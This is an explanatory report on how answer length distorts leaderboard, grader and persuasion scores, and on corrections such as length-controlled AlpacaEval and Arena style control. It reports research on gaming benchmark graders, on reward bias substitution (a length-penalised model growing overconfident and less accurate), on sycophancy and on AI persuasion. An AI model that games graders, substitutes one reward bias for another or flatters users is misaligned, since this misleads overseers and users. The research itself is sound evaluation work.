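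AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Dubois and colleagues corrected, shows how much length can change a score. For each of its 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that a model's answer is better than the answer from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to be as concise as possible, or to give as much detail as possible. Against its own ordinary answers, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. Giving more detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the 18.3% for Mixtral 8x7B's ordinary answers.

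Some of that change may be deserved, because detail can make an answer better. But people read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, not of the instructions the models were given. AlpacaEval's creators didn't correct for length at first because they found that people, like the grader, preferred longer answers. They began correcting for it after developers competing on the leaderboard exploited the grader's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

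### Setting the length in advance

The most reliable method is to choose a length at random and tell the chatbot to write to it, which prevents confounding. To attribute a difference in the score to length alone, researchers must also assume that the instruction changes only the number of words, but a tight limit usually cuts content as well as padding. The experiment still gives a sound estimate of how the score changes when a developer tells the chatbot to write less.

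Researchers can also give every persuader the same word limit, as Hackenburg and colleagues roughly did when they held an AI to the debaters' message length. But a shared limit can favour one side. A 50-word limit gives a terse chatbot plenty of room but forces a wordy one to drop most of its case, and the ranking might reverse at 300 words. Researchers can test for this by comparing the persuaders at several lengths.

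Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, matched lengths by adjusting the training. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B with three methods that discourage long answers, including their own, and tuned each until the model wrote roughly 30% fewer tokens than a version trained for quality alone. Their method averaged 32.3 across three benchmarks, and the other two averaged 29.2 and 29.1. The average lengths were within 2% of each other, so a difference in total length can't easily explain the 3-point lead. However, the token counts include the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which a grader normally doesn't see, so the answers themselves could still have differed in length.

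Researchers who don't set a length for AI responses can at least check that lengths are similar across conditions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict facts such as whether a student would pass a course. It explained its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, and 320 people then made their own judgements. Average word counts were similar in the three styles, so length is unlikely to have hidden or created a difference between them. But some participants saw a prediction with no explanation, and the check can't show whether people followed the AI more often with explanations because of the reasons in them or because there was text to read. Marusich and colleagues also cite earlier findings that prompts for different persuasive styles produce very different lengths,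 and that limits on length can make a text less persuasive.

A length-matched baseline deals with a narrower problem. It gives the simpler of two methods as much text as the more elaborate one, so that the elaborate one can't do better just by using more text. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, used one to test a method for predicting which arguments change people's minds. They took 807 pairs of replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that persuade them. Each pair had one reply that persuaded the poster and one on the same topic that didn't. A language model analysed each reply for six persuasion strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation or oversimplifying a problem, and scored its persuasiveness after each analysis. The method picked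 the reply with the higher average score as the winner.

The instructions for this method were longer than a plain request to judge persuasiveness, and the extra length might have helped the model. So the researchers wrote six general instructions that were even longer but mentioned no strategies, and averaged the six scores. Gemma 3 12B picked the winner in 57.6% of pairs with the general instructions and 62.8% with the strategies. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figures were 60.6% and 60.7%, a difference of one pair.

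This baseline matches the length of the grader's instructions, not the length of the arguments. Labruna and colleagues used pairs of replies that earlier researchers had matched by topic, so the winning replies may have been longer. If so, a grader that favoured long replies would have scored well. A baseline that always picks the longer reply would test this. If it were right 60% of the time, the graders' scores would be weak evidence that they can recognise a persuasive argument.

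### The length-controlled AlpacaEval formula

When the answers already exist, researchers can estimate how much length affected the grader and subtract that part. Dubois and colleagues do this with a logistic regression:

probability that the grader prefers the model's answer = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

Here logistic(z) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and positive numbers become more than 50%. The three terms are:

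- model term = θ_m − θ_b, the difference in general strength between the model *m* and the baseline *b*
- length term = φ × tanh((length of the model's answer − length of the baseline's answer) ÷ *s*), where *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions
- instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x, where γ_x is the difficulty of instruction *x* for the baseline and the ψs set how much this difficulty affects the comparison

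Dividing by *s* puts the difference in length on a common scale, where zero still means that the answers are equally long. The tanh function is nearly straight for small differences but levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones, so the first 100 extra words can affect the grader much more than the third 100. Each model has its own coefficient φ, which is the strength of the effect.

The researchers estimate the difficulty of the instructions from all the models together, then fit the other coefficients one model at a time. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the scores of the existing ones. To get the corrected score, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

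length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(model term + instruction term)

The same calculation would work for a grader that picks the more persuasive of two messages about fuel duty. Suppose a chatbot has a model term of −0.3, an instruction term of 0.1 and a φ of 0.8, and *s* is 100 words.

| Length of the chatbot's message | Length term | Sum of the three terms | Probability of winning |
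|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words longer than the baseline's | 0.8 × tanh(3) = 0.80 | 0.60 | 64% |
| 100 words longer | 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Equally long | 0 | −0.20 | 45% |

The chatbot usually wins when its message is 100 words longer, but the formula predicts it would usually lose at equal length. Another 200 words would raise its chance of winning by only 4 percentage points.

On AlpacaEval, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also changed how models ranked. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers less than half as long as those of a Mistral-based model from Snorkel. The correction raised this GPT-4 version's win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places. The Snorkel model's win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped eight places.

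Dubois and colleagues compared the new ranking with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for an improvement was borderline (p = .07). Arena's voters can favour long answers too, so the closer match suggests only that GPT-4 Turbo had given length more weight than people do. An influence score would need a different check, such as whether the correction brings a grader's ranking of persuaders closer to the ranking by measured belief change.

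### Where the regression breaks down

The formula works badly when the two sets of answers hardly overlap in length. Suppose a chatbot's messages are always at least 300 words longer than the baseline's, so tanh stays close to 1, and the chatbot wins about 65% of the time. A model term of 0.6 with no length effect fits these results, and so does a model term of zero with a φ of 0.6. The corrected win rate is 65% in the first case and 50% in the second, and more messages of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

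Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty for large values of φ, so when the cause of a result is unclear, the formula attributes more of it to the model and less to length. The penalty is meant to stop developers from gaming the score. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only the ones that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and the corrected score would come mainly from the good answers. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty. The penalty reduced it to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

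The correction also assumes a particular shape for the effect of length. Its tanh function can only rise or fall as length increases, so it can't represent a grader that prefers 150 words to both 50 and 400. The formula also gives length the same effect on every instruction, though a long answer may be welcome when someone asks for an essay but irritating when they ask for the date of an event. And if a model writes longer answers when it has more relevant information, the regression will attribute some of the effect of that information to length. Dubois and colleagues tested the correction only on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are fairly simple and in English.

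Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, later also used the length correction to judge how well chatbots adapt their answers to a particular user. Their reward model had favored wordy answers that mentioned the user's traits without making real use of them, so an uncorrected score could have rewarded the same fault. They dropped the instruction term from the formula, which leaves much less to estimate and is useful with a test of only 300 questions. But if a model writes more on the questions that the baseline answers poorly, this simpler formula may wrongly attribute the effect of the baseline's weakness to length.

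### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In 2024, Chatbot Arena began correcting people's votes in a similar way. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, started from the site's usual ranking method, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. They added the number of headings, bold phrases and lists in each answer, along with a measure of length:

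length difference = (tokens in answer A − tokens in answer B) ÷ (tokens in answer A + tokens in answer B)

With this measure, a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between responses of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between responses of 40 and 20. Length influenced the votes more than any of the formatting features did. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place on hard prompts.

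AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, but Arena estimates one for all of them. This makes it easier to correct for length when a chatbot always writes long answers, because votes on other chatbots also help to estimate the effect. But the shared coefficient will subtract too much from the score of a chatbot that fills its extra words with useful detail, and too little from one that fills them with repetition.

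Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational. In their example, a step-by-step explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so the regression attributes some of the improvement to style. They planned to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

Public leaderboards now routinely use this method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the list of style features, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control in its ranking method. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without the correction. Weng and colleagues handle length differently in Arena-Hard-v2, which uses a model to grade answers to difficult prompts. They print the average answer length beside each score so that readers can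 see how many more tokens a higher-scoring model used.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May the site extended the same regression to two other biases. In votes from one part of the site, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation. Correcting for position is safer than correcting for length, because appearing on the left can't make an answer better.

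### Reading off the preference at equal length

A simpler regression works when each text is paired with one that differs in a single deliberate respect. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) used it in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, a study of advice to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. They had a language model rewrite people's replies to be more receptive, which means showing that one understands the other person's view while still disagreeing. Nearly all the rewrites (97.9%) kept the original verdict, but graders gave them much higher sycophancy scores. The researchers then asked 200 people to compare original and rewritten replies. Half of the originals were written by people and half by chatbots.

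To keep length from affecting the comparison, they chose original replies of 50 to 300 words. The rewrites were 6.5 words longer on average for human replies and 0.6 words shorter for chatbots' replies. They then fitted this equation:

rating of the rewrite − rating of the original = α + β × (words in the rewrite − words in the original) + error

Each extra word changes the predicted gap by β. When the two replies are equally long, the β term is zero, so the intercept α is the predicted preference at equal length. For human replies, the rewrites scored 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, and the equal-length estimate was 1.51 (95% interval 1.32 to 1.69). For chatbots' replies, the rewrites scored 0.13 points higher, and the equal-length estimate was 0.14.

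The close agreement is mostly due to the matching, which left the regression very little to correct. In this kind of regression, α equals the average gap in ratings minus β times the average gap in words. Even if each extra word had raised the rating by 0.01 points, or one point per 100 words, an average gap of 6.5 words would have accounted for less than 0.07 points.

The intercept is much less reliable when the gap in length is large. Suppose an AI's messages are 200 to 300 words longer than human ones, with an average gap of 250, and score 10 points higher for persuasiveness on a 100-point scale. If β is 0.02 points per word, the AI's advantage at equal length is 5 points. The advantage is 7.5 points if β is 0.01, and 2.5 points if β is 0.03. No pair in the data comes close to equal length, so the estimate depends on extending a straight line well beyond the evidence. The intercept is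 most reliable when some texts are longer than their partners and others are shorter.

Isley and colleagues applied the equation to people's preferences. Researchers could also apply it to sycophancy scores by replacing the ratings with a grader's scores for the two versions. They would still have to assume that the rewrites that gained the most words didn't also change more in other ways.

### Rates per 100 words and length bands

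Dividing a score by length is the easiest correction, and it suits things a grader can count, such as manipulative passages. The resulting rate is only comparable between long and short texts if the count grows in proportion to length. If a chatbot flatters the user once at the start of every reply, for example, its longer replies will have a lower rate. A developer can also lower the rate by padding replies.

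A per-word rate suits belief change even less, because the first arguments usually change beliefs more than later ones, so ranking chatbots by rate would favour whichever stopped soonest. Hackenburg and colleagues' word-limited AI moved opinions by about 2.8 points per 100 words it wrote and the unlimited one by 0.7, yet the unlimited AI was more persuasive overall.

Sorting answers into length bands avoids assuming any particular relationship between length and influence. The researcher groups answers by length, such as under 100 words and 100 to 200 words, compares the chatbots within each group and averages the results. The bands must be narrow enough that the answers in each are similar in length, but narrower bands contain fewer answers, which makes the averages less stable. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* used 200-word bands, in which one answer could be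 several times as long as another.

Dubois and colleagues compared simple versions of both methods with their regression. One divided the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The other averaged the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate for shorter ones. Lower figures are better in the last two columns of the table.

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise, ordinary and detailed answers | Points gained by cutting bad answers short |
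|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Division did surprisingly well and was the hardest of the three corrections to cheat. However, the result is not a true win rate, so two models' scores against each other may not add up to 100%.

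The last row shows how a nearly empty band can distort the score. Suppose a developer cuts 800 of 805 answers to a few characters, and all 800 lose. The other five are slightly longer than the baseline's and win 90% of the time. The ordinary win rate is under 1%, but the average of the two bands' win rates is 45%, because the band with five answers counts as much as the band with 800. The same distortion can happen without cheating if one chatbot almost always writes more than the other.

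### Belief change and graded text

Researchers measuring changes in people's beliefs should set the length of the messages in advance. Isley's participants could compare two replies side by side, but someone who has formed an opinion from a short message can't then read the long version as if for the first time. Each length therefore needs its own randomly assigned group. In live conversations, researchers should control the length of the chatbot's messages and, if possible, the number of exchanges. Adjusting for the total word count afterwards is risky because participants help determine that count.

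Researchers have more options with graded text, because a model grader can score thousands of answers cheaply and seeing one version doesn't affect how it scores the next. Regression is a reasonable choice for a leaderboard with many chatbots and widely varying answer lengths. For a sycophancy test, researchers can generate the same verdict at several lengths and estimate the difference at equal length. For manipulation, a rate per 100 words is useful alongside the raw count.

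In all these cases, publishing the uncorrected score too, as Arena does, lets readers see how much the ranking depends on the correction. This matters especially for influence scores, because the extra words may have persuaded people and not just the grader.

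## The case against removing length from influence scores

People read a chatbot's answers at whatever length it writes them. If a chatbot persuades partly by writing a lot, a score that removes the effect of length understates its influence on the people who use it.

Suppose model A makes 12 claims in a 300-word answer and model B makes 4 in a 100-word answer. Suppose also that each claim moves a reader by 0.3 points, about the slope Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025.

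- total effect of A = 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 points
- total effect of B = 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points

Model A changes opinions three times as much as model B. But both make 4 claims per 100 words, and if they keep to that rate, they will be equally persuasive at any shared length, so adjusting for length makes them look equal. Both results are correct, but only the unadjusted one measures how much each model changes opinions at the length it actually writes.

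| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which model will change opinions more if a company releases both as they are? | Total effects | A, by 3.6 points to 1.2 |
| Which model makes better use of a 100-word box on a website? | Effects at 100 words | Equal, at 1.2 points |
| Which model would persuade more if a campaign asked both for 300 words? | Effects at 300 words | Equal, at 3.6 points |

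A regulator who wants to know how a released chatbot affects the public needs its total effect, including any effect of length. Researchers need a comparison at equal length to find out whether one chatbot argues better than another.

The equal-length result can also depend on which length the researcher picks. If B ran out of material and made only 6 claims in 300 words, the models would still be equal at 100 words, but at 300 words A would lead 3.6 points to 1.8. Dubois and colleagues use the length of the baseline's answers. They list as a limitation that their method assumes people want an equal-length comparison. That assumption usually holds for a leaderboard of general quality.

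The policy debates that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in 2026 are a real example of the same split. The AI beat coached debaters by 4.1 points when it wrote freely, and tied with them when it had to write at human length and speed. The tie helps explain where the AI's advantage comes from, but it doesn't measure the effect on people who talked to the unconstrained AI. Among those who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

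### When only the grader responds to length

The objection has no force if the extra words affect only the grader, because removing their effect then makes the score more accurate.

If length affects both readers and the grader, the researcher should remove only the part of the grader's preference for length that readers don't share. Setting the whole effect of length to zero removes too much. Data in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* show how large this overcorrection can be. The table gives win rates for three kinds of GPT-4 answers, which GPT-4 also graded.

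| Type of answer | People, answers as written | Grader, uncorrected | Grader, length-controlled | People, answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The uncorrected scores were within about 5 percentage points of people's preferences between the answers as written, while the length-controlled scores were off by 7 to 24 points. When people compared answers of similar length, which is the comparison the correction was designed for, the length-controlled scores were off by 2 to 10 points and the uncorrected scores by 10 to 14. The length-controlled scores also ranked the third kind of answer below the second, which people didn't do in either comparison. These are preferences about quality, not changes in belief, but an influence score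 could go wrong in the same way.

### Bias from comparing answers of equal length

Adjusting for length afterwards can give the wrong answer even when a researcher wants an equal-length comparison. Random assignment gives each chatbot a similar mix of readers. But if the length of a chatbot's answers depends on a reader's first message, the readers who get long answers from one chatbot may differ from those who get long answers from another.

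Suppose chatbots C and D each talk to 100 people, half of them interested in the topic and half sceptical. Interested people change their views by 10 points and sceptical people by 2, regardless of which chatbot they talk to or how long its answers are. C gives long answers to everyone who is interested and to half of the sceptics. D gives long answers only to the interested people.

| | Chatbot C | Chatbot D |
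|---|---|---|
| People who got long answers | 50 interested, 25 sceptical | 50 interested |
| Their average change | 7.3 points | 10 points |
| People who got short answers | 25 sceptical | 50 sceptical |
| Their average change | 2 points | 2 points |
| Average change for everyone | 6 points | 6 points |

The full trial correctly finds no difference between C and D. Comparing only the long answers makes C look 2.7 points worse, because C's long-answer group includes sceptics and D's doesn't. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

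Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, because it comes from adjusting for something the treatment partly caused. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate it with a school civics class meant to raise voter turnout. A researcher might compare students who took the class with students who didn't, but include only those with little interest in politics at the end of the course. The class will have raised the interest of students who were easy to engage, so those who took it and are still uninterested are unusually hard to reach. The uninterested students who never took it are a more ordinary group and may vote more, which would make the class look harmful.

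In its simplest form, the bias works like this:

estimated effect = true effect + effect of the hidden trait × difference in how common the trait is

In the example with the two chatbots, the true difference is zero. Interest adds 8 points, and 67% of C's long-answer group is interested compared with 100% of D's, so the estimated difference is 8 × (0.67 − 1), or about −2.7 points. The bias can be positive or negative and of any size, and researchers usually can't calculate it because they haven't measured the trait.

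Montgomery and colleagues also produced the bias in their own experiment. They showed 1,234 people a short biography of a judge on Colorado's supreme court. For a random half, the biography also said that Donald Trump had named her as a possible U.S. Supreme Court nominee. Most participants leaned Democratic, and the addition lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

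The researchers then adjusted for how far each person thought the judge's politics were from their own, which people rated after reading the biography. The effect shrank to 0.06 points and was no longer statistically significant. Among people who felt close to her, the effect reversed, and the addition seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The addition had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading it.

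Even specialists often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had adjusted for, or selected people by, something the treatment could have changed. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, explains that such comparisons generally have no causal meaning unless the treatment has no effect on the adjusted variable for any person. Length would meet that condition only if each reader would get equally long answers from both chatbots, in which case there would be no difference in length to adjust for.

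The same problem affects estimates of the AI's lead over human persuaders who make the same number of claims. A human who makes as many claims as an AI is probably unusually well prepared or paired with an unusually talkative participant. This may partly explain why the estimated lead changed sign when Hackenburg and colleagues added the constrained AI to the analysis. Their length limit doesn't have this problem, because they assigned it at random before the conversations began.

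Removing length is less risky for fixed messages than for live conversations, because a fixed message's length can't change in response to the reader. It can still vary with the topic and the available evidence.

Regressions that adjust for length also need some answers of similar length from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), which used length-controlled AlpacaEval to compare training methods, notes that the benchmark doesn't check for this overlap and that a lack of it may have distorted one of the paper's results. The paper suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers when there is too little overlap. This would bring the method closer to an experiment that sets length in advance.

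The correction also doesn't remove all of length's influence. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that a model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length it was told to write changed. Some of that variation may reflect differences in answer quality, but a developer could still raise the score by choosing the right length.

### Shorter answers and overconfidence

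Another objection is that reducing length may strengthen some other bias. When training can no longer raise the reward through one bias, it does so through another, which Lamparth and colleagues call "reward bias substitution". This matters only when developers use the adjusted score to train a chatbot or choose between versions, because adjusting a published score doesn't change any chatbot.

They demonstrated it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning on the scores of an existing reward model, minus a penalty for length:

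training reward = reward model's score − penalty × (tokens ÷ 100)

They trained the model four times at each of three length penalties. At the highest penalty, 50 extra tokens lowered the reward by 4 points. They then measured the length of the model's answers to ordinary prompts, its accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended trivia questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), and the probability it assigned to its trivia answers being right.

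| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes in the last column. With the penalty, the model became more confident but got more trivia questions wrong, and its confidence became less useful for telling which answers were right. A developer who tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty had worked.

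Most of the overconfidence came from the loss of accuracy, which fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose by 4. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty is wide (0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 with no penalty).

Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging. Caveats take up space, and earlier research found that reward models tend to favour confident answers, so dropping caveats could raise the reward in two ways. But they didn't test whether this reward model scored confident answers higher during training. Less hedging also wouldn't explain why more answers were wrong. Refusing more questions could lower the model's accuracy, but they didn't check whether it had begun to do so.

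The penalty didn't significantly change sycophancy, but the untrained model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when challenged, which may have left little room for an increase.

The result could matter for influence because Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive answers. Shorter answers might therefore make a chatbot trained to be brief less persuasive, but it might regain some of that persuasiveness by sounding more certain, while being wrong more often. This is speculative, since Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure persuasion, and a model that reports a higher probability doesn't necessarily write more assertively.

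The experiment also used only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. A larger model might shorten its answers without losing accuracy, or another reward model might push it towards a different bias. The experiment shows that a length penalty can have this side effect, but it's poor evidence of how often that happens.

### The limits of a fixed test set

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can't reliably detect this substitution with a test set of answers gathered in advance. Even if a corrected reward model's scores for those answers no longer depend on length, a chatbot trained on the corrected scores will write different answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently.

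The proof describes four cases with the same test set, reward model and correction. Every score that anyone could calculate from the test set is identical in all four, even for someone who knows the true quality of each answer. Only the chatbot's starting point differs, but training has four different outcomes:

- The answers improve, and no other bias changes.
- The answers improve, but another bias changes.
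- Another bias changes, and the answers don't improve.
- The answers get worse, and no other bias changes.

We can see why in the simplified setting of the proof, where the reward is a weighted sum of features such as length and confidence. Removing length from the reward changes the trained chatbot's confidence by this amount:

change in confidence = −(weight on length × covariance of length and confidence) ÷ pull towards the starting model

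The covariance is negative if the starting model's shorter answers tend to be more confident, and zero if length and confidence are unrelated. If the weight is 0.5 and the pull is 0.1, confidence rises by 0.1 when the covariance is −0.02 and doesn't change when it is zero. The developer can't learn the covariance from the test set, because the starting model didn't write the answers in it.

A second theorem shows that the developer can tell the four outcomes apart by measuring the true quality and the other biases in the trained chatbot's own answers, with and without the correction. Persuasion experiments in which people talk to the finished chatbot already use its own answers, so the first theorem doesn't apply to them. But researchers would still miss a substitution if they recorded only length and belief change.

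The first theorem shows that test-set scores can mislead, but not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models. Accuracy on a fixed test set had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the models picked the best of several drafts, and 0.61 with results when developers used the models to train a chatbot. Test-set scores are therefore useful for choosing between reward models, but they can't show that a correction worked.

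Lamparth and colleagues tested two published length corrections on five reward models. One correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all the answers together. But a reward model that picks the best of 64 drafts compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, the chosen draft was correct on 67.9% of school mathematics problems, down from 71.5% before the correction. The other correction weakened the correlation among answers to the same prompt, and with four of the five reward models it led to better choices on general instructions. Length corrections can therefore work, but a developer has to check them on the comparisons that the reward model will make.

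Few developers have published such checks. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works that tried to remove biases, often including length, from reward models or preference training. Five made answers worse in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the researchers' own tests. Twelve improved answers but didn't measure enough other biases to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on a chatbot's answers. None of the 30 measured whether the trained chatbot expressed more confidence. Some of these methods may well have removed a bias cleanly, but the published results aren't enough to show it.

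### Reporting both scores

Defenders of length control can accept these points and reply that an unadjusted score can miss how persuasive a model would be if it wrote more. Model B's total effect of 1.2 points depends on its usual length of 100 words, which a campaign could change with one line of instructions. A low unadjusted score might therefore reassure people about a model that is as persuasive as A when asked for longer answers.

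Publishing both scores deals with much of the disagreement. If A scored 3.6 points as released and 1.2 points at 100 words, and B scored 1.2 on both, readers could see that A has more influence and that its lead comes from writing more. Dubois and colleagues already report both raw and length-corrected scores for general quality. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, had a win rate of 29.0% before the correction and 40.4% after it.

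Two scores still won't show whether a chatbot trained to write less has picked up another bias. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained chatbot's own answers, and repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families. Sycophancy should be measured despite the null result in their experiment. The Reddit answers that endorsed the user were shorter, so training a chatbot to be brief might also train it to endorse the user.

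Researchers could also measure factual accuracy and claims per 100 words. The length limit in the policy debates also led the AI to make more claims per 100 words, so even that experiment changed more than length. No list can cover every feature, and Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to claim only that they found no substitution among the features they measured.
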